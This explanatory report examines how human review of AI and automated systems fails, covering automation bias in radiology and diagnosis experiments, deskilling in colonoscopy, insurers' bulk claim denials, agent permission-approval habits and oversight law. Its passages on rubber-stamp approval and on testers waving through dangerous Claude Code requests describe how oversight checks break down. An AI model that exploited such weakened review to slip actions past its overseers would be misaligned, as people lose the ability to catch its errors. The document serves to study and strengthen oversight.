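*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. With the automation off, the pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

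These causes take effect at different speeds. Vigilance can decline within an hour, automation bias can appear on the first day of use, and deskilling presumably takes months or years. Automation bias may also grow as the reviewer sees the system get more cases right, which is also when the errors they are looking for become rare.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They showed the radiologists each image alongside a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The supposed AI rating was correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

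| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists, who differed in experience, were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the images correctly.

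The gap overstates the harm because it compares results with correct advice to results with wrong advice. Correct suggestions must account for some of the 80%, and the results don't show how the same radiologists would have done alone. A wrong rating could also be one category off on the scale rather than a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

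A team at the University of Nottingham has since run a similar experiment with a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the results, published in July 2026. Ten readers first interpreted the mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with the AI, which marked suspicious areas. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had not marked. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

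The AI's false alarms did not lower the readers' accuracy in the same way. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity was higher with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). In one of these cases, six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, even though it had placed three marks on the images. The highest score the AI gave in that case was 35 out of 100, which the readers may have found reassuringly low.

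Cameras recorded where the readers looked. The readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. This small difference seems unlikely to explain a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing because the AI had not marked it.

Experience may protect reviewers better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for weak spots in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated normal scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false alarm. An expert can examine and reject the specific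 finding the AI flags, but has no prompt to look again when the AI misses something. Each experience level included only a few readers, so one unusually confident expert could have made a large difference.

### Wrong drafts and wrong diagnoses

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on written drafts. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages in a simulation, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors:

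- a typing error in a drug's name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each of the four errors in AI-drafted patient messages was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

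Automation bias seems to explain the result better than the researchers' suggestion that vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were fine. Each doctor reviewed only 18 messages, which is a short task, and 22% of them contained errors, which is not rare. Ignorance could also explain part of the result. Some of the doctors might have given the outdated vaccination advice without an AI draft, and the experiment had no group writing replies from scratch for comparison.

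A randomised trial removes that doubt by giving a comparison group good advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the advice as the model wrote it, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

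Doctors given sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the faulty advice appeared in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points.

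About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training course did not make the doctors immune to the model's errors. It may have reduced their mistakes, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

Reviewers' readiness to follow AI advice is useful when the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which correct AI support greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were alone. People were also more likely to defer to an AI when its output was harder to check. A summary of a 300-page patient record may therefore get less scrutiny than a suggested dose, since the reviewer would have to read the record to verify the summary.

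### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

A reviewer who has lost the underlying skill can't catch an error however hard they try. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

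Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged about 28 years' experience.

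The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations that met the study's criteria rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera,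 which is when they do most of the searching. Doctors who hurried this step would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

With AI, the doctors' detection rate was only 25.3%. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 points, which would have taken these doctors from 28% to about 36%. Either their performance had dropped so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues think an effect on the doctors is more likely. They suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided examinations by doctors who were already used to having it.

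Even if the AI caused the fall, three months seems too short for people with decades of practice to lose a skill. They may have been paying less attention because they had come to expect help, a kind of dependence that might go away once the AI was removed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed the same 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

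| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither group got significantly worse after it was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain after the AI was removed nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

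The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was introduced were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

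### When the system improves and the reviewer does not

Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 replies a month, 4% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. The vendor then improves the system so that only 1% of drafts are wrong, but the catch rate falls to 30% because errors are rarer and the reviewers trust the system more.

| | Old system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 100 |
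| Errors caught | 280 | 30 |
| Errors that reach patients | 120 (1.2%) | 70 (0.7%) |
| Drafts read for each error caught | 36 | 333 |

The system makes 75% fewer errors, but the number that reach patients falls by only 42%. If reviewers had still caught 70% of errors, only 30 would have reached patients.

Patients are still better off than before, and in this example they would be even if the reviewers caught nothing, since 100 errors are fewer than 120. But if the vendor had only halved the error rate, to 2%, any catch rate below 40% would have let through more errors than the old system did. A hospital that approved the update based only on the vendor's error rate would not know whether more or fewer errors were reaching patients.

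The last row of the table matters to whoever pays for the review. A doctor who reads 333 drafts to find one error will reasonably wonder whether the review is worth the time, even though that error could be in the draft about the child with ketoacidosis.

A catch rate can also fall when the reviewers haven't changed. Suppose the old system made 400 errors, of which 300 were obvious, such as a reply addressed to the wrong patient, and 100 were subtle. The reviewers caught 250 of the obvious errors and 30 of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. If the update removes every obvious error, the same people working just as carefully catch 30 of the 100 subtle ones, and the catch rate drops to 30%. More breaks or warnings about complacency would not restore it. To recognise this, a hospital has to record what kinds of errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

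### What is known from daily work

Most of these experiments were short, and few measured change over time. They also contained far more errors or diseases than ordinary work does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish experiment on the effects of prevalence and AI support, used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have it. If the rare-target effect holds in the clinic, reviewers there will miss a larger share of cases than they do in the laboratory. But users in a real hospital would soon lose trust in an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, which might make them more careful.

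Reviewers' catch rate in practice has been measured for one older technology, the computer interpretation of electrocardiograms, which has been in use for decades. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, so they caught about 75% of the errors. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

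For newer systems, the available figures are mostly approval rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. The company infers that many users approve by reflex, and used the figure to argue for letting the program proceed without asking each time. The inference is plausible, but an approval rate can't establish it. If 3% of the requests were harmful and users refused exactly those, they would catch every harmful request and still approve 97% overall.

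People seem to supervise the program less closely as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users let it run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Experienced users may have good reason to trust the program, may have grown careless, or may be bringing it different kinds of task. The rising acceptance rate at one site in the British trial of a shared X-ray monitor was similarly ambiguous.

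Doctors who handle real patient messages appear much choosier than those in Biro's simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. In other pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. People who discard four drafts out of five are not approving everything by reflex, but they may be discarding drafts for being too long or too bland, and could still keep a confident, well-written draft that contains a mistake.

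To measure a real decline, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers through months of ordinary work and establish the correct answer for a sample of outputs, including ones the reviewers accepted. The Norwegian endoscopy trial comes closest in length, but it measured how well doctors detected polyps, not how often they noticed the AI's mistakes.

### What has raised catch rates

Airport security has long used planted errors. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they found them. Wolfe and colleagues tested the principle in 2007 by giving people short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback. People then missed fewer targets during the long stretches between bursts, when targets were rare. This was mostly because they were more willing to report something, so false alarms rose as well.

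Planting errors also lets a hospital estimate its reviewers' catch rate, which it could otherwise do only by checking accepted outputs a second time. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish 70% from 30%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or the estimate will not reflect how often reviewers catch real errors. The hospital also needs a reliable way to keep drafts with planted errors from reaching patients when a doctor approves them.

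Another approach is to make people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in a 2021 online experiment with other designs that make users think first. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. The evidence in medicine is thinner. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers showed six radiologists an AI's ratings for 200 mammography examinations, after secretly altering 30% of the ratings. The article recommends that radiologists first read the images unaided and write down their conclusions, but the experiment did not test this. Recording a judgment first takes longer, and a doctor may still abandon a correct opinion when the AI disagrees, but there will be a record of the change.

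Explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is roughly half the loss that faulty advice caused in the earlier trial in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models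 and comparisons.

The trial was probably an easy test of the traffic light, because the researchers had planted the errors and the other models had a good chance of noticing them. When a model makes an error of its own, the other models may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

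Cutting the number of alerts addresses alert fatigue directly. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction warnings. One sorted the warnings by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. Its doctors complied with 29% of the warnings that interrupted them, compared with 10% at the other hospital, where every warning interrupted doctors. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the first hospital's system blocked the most dangerous orders outright, which guaranteed compliance with those warnings.

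Fewer alerts usually mean more missed events, so reducing alerts helps only if staff act on a larger share of those that remain. Suppose nurses act on 60% of the imaginary risk tool's alerts and so reach 240 of the 400 patients it correctly flags each month. The hospital then raises the threshold, which lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70% and raises specificity from 90% to 95%. Alerts fall from 1,350 to 825, and the tool correctly flags 350 patients. If the nurses act on 80% of the new alerts, they reach 280 patients, 40 more than before. If they still act on 60%, they reach only 210. They would need to act on at least 69% to reach as many patients as before, and the hospital can tell whether they do only by measuring their response rate before and after the change. The Nottingham results are another reason for caution, because readers did worst on the cancers that the AI left unmarked.

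Mori told Scientific American that deskilling has no established remedy. Regular work without AI may not be enough, because the Polish centres already had days without it, and detection fell on those days.

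## How required human review turns into routine approval

Even skilled, rested reviewers will approve almost everything if their employer gives them no time to read and no reason to object. Routine approval then results from how the organisation has set up the work.

### A workflow that favours approval

Suppose a clinic asks its doctors to check AI-drafted replies to patients, and 1% of the drafts are wrong. The clinic sets an hourly target for how many drafts each doctor clears. Sending a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means choosing a reason from a menu and writing a new reply. A weekly report shows whose queue each late reply was in, but a doctor who sends a wrong draft can say that the software wrote it and that most colleagues would have sent it too.

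A manager could defend each of these arrangements, but together they make approval the quickest and safest choice for the doctor. A doctor who sent every draft unread would be right 99% of the time, so nobody would have much reason to notice. The clinic's log wouldn't help if it recorded only who clicked and when. Walia and Rawal warn that such a log will show that a human reviewed every case, whether or not anyone did.

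### The time budget

Walia and Rawal give the example of a workflow that pushes a clinician to approve twenty outputs in a minute, which leaves 3 seconds for each. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, so 3 seconds is enough for 12 words. Reading a 150-word message once takes about 38 seconds. Checking it takes longer, because the doctor may have to look up the patient's drugs or recent test results. If that brings the total to 2 minutes, the monthly workload for 10,000 drafts is as follows:

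| Time per draft | What the doctor can do | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Read 12 words and click | 8 |
| 38 seconds | Read the draft once | 106 |
| 2 minutes | Read it and check the patient's record | 333 |

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month. Clicking through the drafts takes one person one day, while checking them takes two people the whole month. A clinic that sets aside only one day has in effect decided not to check the drafts, even if its policy requires it to.

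Some outputs take little time to check. A radiologist who has already studied an image can judge a yes-or-no suggestion about it in seconds. But for any tool, an approval committee can calculate before launch whether reviewers will have enough time, using only the expected volume, the time a proper check takes and the hours available.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-documented example involves software much simpler than modern AI. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). It compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness, and flags claims that don't match. In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds.

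In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors were signing claim rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 16 doctors working full time for both months.

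One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the same two months. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every working day would have had less than 10 seconds for each. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and it could have used the same figures to see that nobody was reading the files.

Cost explains much of this. According to former executives, having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it could bring the cost of a denial to a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about as much, so paying the claim had been cheaper. Signing denials in bulk made them cheap. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test.

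Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Appeals are also a poor way to find out how many denials are wrong. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna in which Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a success rate of about 80% for appeals against a different kind of denial, the refusal of advance approval. If 5% of the 300,000 PxDx patients appealed and 80% of them won, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total, but learn nothing about the 285,000 that weren't appealed. Patients who don't appeal probably have weaker cases on average, so nobody can assume that 80% of their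 denials were wrong too.

Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't stop anyone from getting care because they happen after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

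Cigna members filed that lawsuit in a California federal court in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits, along with some plaintiffs' other claims, but let the rest proceed. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of members. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet ruled on whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a review.

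### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth, another large insurer, alleging that it had used a predictive tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing facility stays. The tool, nH Predict, comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth and estimates what care patients will need after they leave hospital, including how long they will stay in a nursing facility. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

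The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case depends on whether they did.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a real safeguard. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve payment but cannot deny it. When they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who review the patient's clinical information individually. The company calls nH Predict a "care support tool" and says it does not decide coverage.

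A management target could weaken this safeguard without changing the written process. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator would have almost no room to depart from the tool's projection if the target applied to each patient, but could still use judgment in individual cases if it applied to the average of many patients.

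A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict tool in 2019. The tool may have contributed to the rise, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, and stricter reviewers could have caused the rise without the tool.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), gave the plaintiffs much of what they would need to find out whether doctors made the decisions. UnitedHealth must produce documents on the pay, performance and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors, as well as its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and the names of the board's members. It can keep the tool's source code and data private. That limit seems sensible, because staff incentives and workloads will probably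 reveal more than the code about the doctors' role.

Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

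### Approval habits with software agents

Programmers approve nearly all of Claude Code's individual requests to act, but Anthropic reports that they reject about two in five of the plans it proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language and needs one decision, at a point when changes are easy to make, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen in the middle of other work. But some users may reject a plan because they dislike its style, so the comparison doesn't show that they are good at finding mistakes.

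The company also gave about a thousand paid testers one clearly dangerous request each during a coding session, and only about one in seven refused it. Testers who had already answered many requests refused much less often. An automated check blocked about nine in ten of the same requests.

The testers might have been more careful if their own work had been at stake. But they had a fair chance to catch the problem, since the request was plainly dangerous and one click would have shown them the answer.

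Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than beginners do, which may be a sensible adaptation. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, they also interrupt it more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, credit and employment. Its duties do not apply yet. When they do, providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, correctly interpret its output, override it and stop it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act warns of automation bias. The warning may achieve little, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed faulty advice. A separate article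 requires deploying organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time for a review or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are several exceptions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that most AI systems probably fall outside the rule because a person has some part in the decision. An organisation could then escape the rule by adding somebody who clicks "approve". The paper's title refers to language that uses a human's presence to make a system look safer than it is.

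Regulators and courts have partly closed this gap. European data protection authorities have said that human review must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says human input must be "meaningful". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. Adding a nominal reviewer is therefore riskier than the word "solely" suggests, but a regulator would still have to investigate the workflow to discover that the review was nominal.

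California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024, is more specific. It governs health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may refuse care on that ground, and they must first consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A doctor could hardly do so without opening the patient's file. Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would also be less useful under this law, because it covers other software tools. Like the EU's rules, SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the review.

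AB 3030, signed on the same day, rewards nominal review. The text, available in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, requires clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages containing a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. (Walia and Rawal describe the law as requiring disclosure when AI meaningfully contributes to a clinical decision, but it covers only communications with patients.)

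The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, listed this exemption among recent amendments in a summary of the June 2024 version. The exemption is reasonable in one respect, since a doctor who has read a draft carefully and agrees with it has made the message their own, and a disclaimer could make the patient doubt sound advice. But the law does not define "read and reviewed" or require any evidence beyond the provider's word. A clinic that gives its doctors 3 seconds per draft can omit the disclaimer just as a clinic that gives them 2 minutes can, unless somebody shows that the doctors did not read the messages. Patients of the first clinic get less protection than if it had no reviewers, because no disclaimer warns them to be careful.

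Another California bill, AB 2575, in the version considered in committee in April, would have required health care organisations to tell staff that they may override an AI tool when their professional judgment calls for it (California Assembly Committee on Health, 2026). The notice might reassure a nurse who fears blame for disagreeing with the tool, but it would not give her more time to check the tool's output.

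### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that better wording will not fix rules that require human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. By offering a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

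The argument is strongest where an organisation would not have risked using the tool without human review. A welfare office that would never let software cut off benefits by itself may approve the software because a caseworker is supposed to check its decisions. When something goes wrong, the office can blame the caseworker who signed, and the vendor can point out that its product only made a recommendation.

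Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and otherwise tended to do better than either alone. A more accurate model could therefore make the human check less useful. But a team that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the people alone, and an average over short experiments is weak evidence of whether reviewers would catch a rare and dangerous error.

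*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer must have the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and suitable intentions. By this standard, Cigna's doctors failed because they lacked the relevant information, having not opened the files. The independent doctor who did read van Terheyden's record made the right decision. On this view, Green's evidence shows that organisations often fail to provide the conditions for good review, not that people are incapable of it.

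Green's own comments partly support this. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Employers can give reviewers more time. But time would not have been enough in the mammography experiments, where experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they had no hourly target. The weaker form of Green's claim therefore seems right: a human check should not count as a safeguard until someone has measured what it catches.

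Under his alternative, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would review that case before adoption. This process would have exposed a plan to check claims in 1.2 seconds each. But the approval would still rest on evidence from before launch, and the share of errors that reviewers catch can fall afterwards.

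### Paying for review, sampling or doing less

Walia and Rawal say an honest organisation can either pay for the time that real review takes or trust the AI with less. A third option is to review only some outputs. In the clinic from earlier, 100 of the 10,000 drafts each month are wrong. Suppose its doctors catch 70% of errors when they spend 2 minutes on a draft and 30% when they spend 30 seconds.

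| Review | Hours per month | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft, 2 minutes each | 333 | 70 |
| Every draft, 30 seconds each | 83 | 30 |
| A random quarter, 2 minutes each | 83 | about 18 |
| The riskiest quarter, 2 minutes each | 83 | 56, if it contains 80 of the errors |

Full review catches the most errors, but it takes nearly 5 hours of a doctor's time for each error caught. That may be worthwhile if the errors are missed blood clots, but not if they are clumsy sentences.

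Carefully checking a random sample of 2,500 drafts gives a fair estimate of the error rate in the other 7,500, but it misses the three quarters of errors that are in those unread drafts. Sampling alone is therefore suitable only where a mistake does little harm or the clinic can correct it in time.

Reviewing the riskiest quarter of drafts catches many more errors than reviewing a random quarter for the same money, but only if the clinic can identify the riskiest drafts. If that quarter contained just 25 of the errors, reviewing it would be no better than reviewing a random quarter. The clinic could also review a small random sample of the remaining drafts to check whether it is judging risk correctly.

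Limiting what a system may do removes the need for some reviews. Cigna could have let PxDx approve claims that matched its list and either paid the rest, as it used to, or sent each one to a doctor with the file. Claude Code's automated check allows routine actions, blocks risky ones and asks the user only when the program gets stuck, though Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. The clinic could limit the AI to simple messages and have doctors write the rest. This would save less time, but if doctors are too busy to check a draft about chest pain, having the AI write it isn't a safe way to save time.

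AB 3030 lets California clinics send AI-written messages that no clinician has read, if the messages include a disclaimer that AI wrote them and a way to reach a human. For a reminder to fast before a blood test, the disclaimer and a human contact may serve the patient better than approval from a doctor who had 3 seconds to read the message.

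## Who notices a failure and who can stop the system

A doctor who corrects an AI tool's bad draft protects one patient, but the tool can repeat the mistake with others until someone with the power to change it or switch it off learns of it. Walia and Rawal point out that the clinician who notices the problem often does not know whom to tell.

### The path of a warning

Suppose the imaginary risk tool stops receiving some laboratory results and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. Of the 500 patients who have the event each month, it now flags 250 instead of 400, so it misses about 5 more patients a day. One night a nurse notices that three patients who are plainly getting worse have low scores.

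Suppose a clinician notices that a hospital's AI system has missed patients it should have flagged. She could tell the IT service desk, the vendor or the patient safety office. The service desk confirms that the software is running and closes the ticket. The vendor's support staff ask for examples, but privacy rules may stop her from sending them. The safety office mainly investigates harm, and since she spotted the patients in time, it files her report as a near miss.

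Everyone has followed procedure without comparing the tool's scores with what happened to the patients. If the warning waits in these queues for 20 days, the tool will miss about 100 patients it would once have flagged.

A single named owner would help by receiving every warning about the tool, whether from a nurse, the vendor or a statistical alarm. The owner also needs access to the tool's log and time to read it. But an owner who finds the missing laboratory results may have no authority to suspend the tool. If only a committee that meets once a month can suspend it, the average wait is another 15 days, during which another 75 patients are affected.

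Some warnings do lead to action. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 because nurses complained about them. But excess alerts take up every nurse's time, so nurses were bound to complain. When a tool wrongly stops sending alerts, few people complain, because they don't see what they missed and their shift is easier.

### Who answers for a tool after launch

In the 2024 survey of US hospitals, Chang and colleagues found that 74% of those using predictive AI held more than one person or body accountable for evaluating their models. A quarter named four, and 13% named all five on the list. IT staff were the least common choice, at 41%, although a nurse with a software problem might well call them first.

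Several evaluators can be better than one if they do different jobs. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where the staff who use a model, a risk team and internal auditors each check it. The survey covered who evaluates models but not who may switch one off, so a hospital could name five evaluators and still have nobody with that power.

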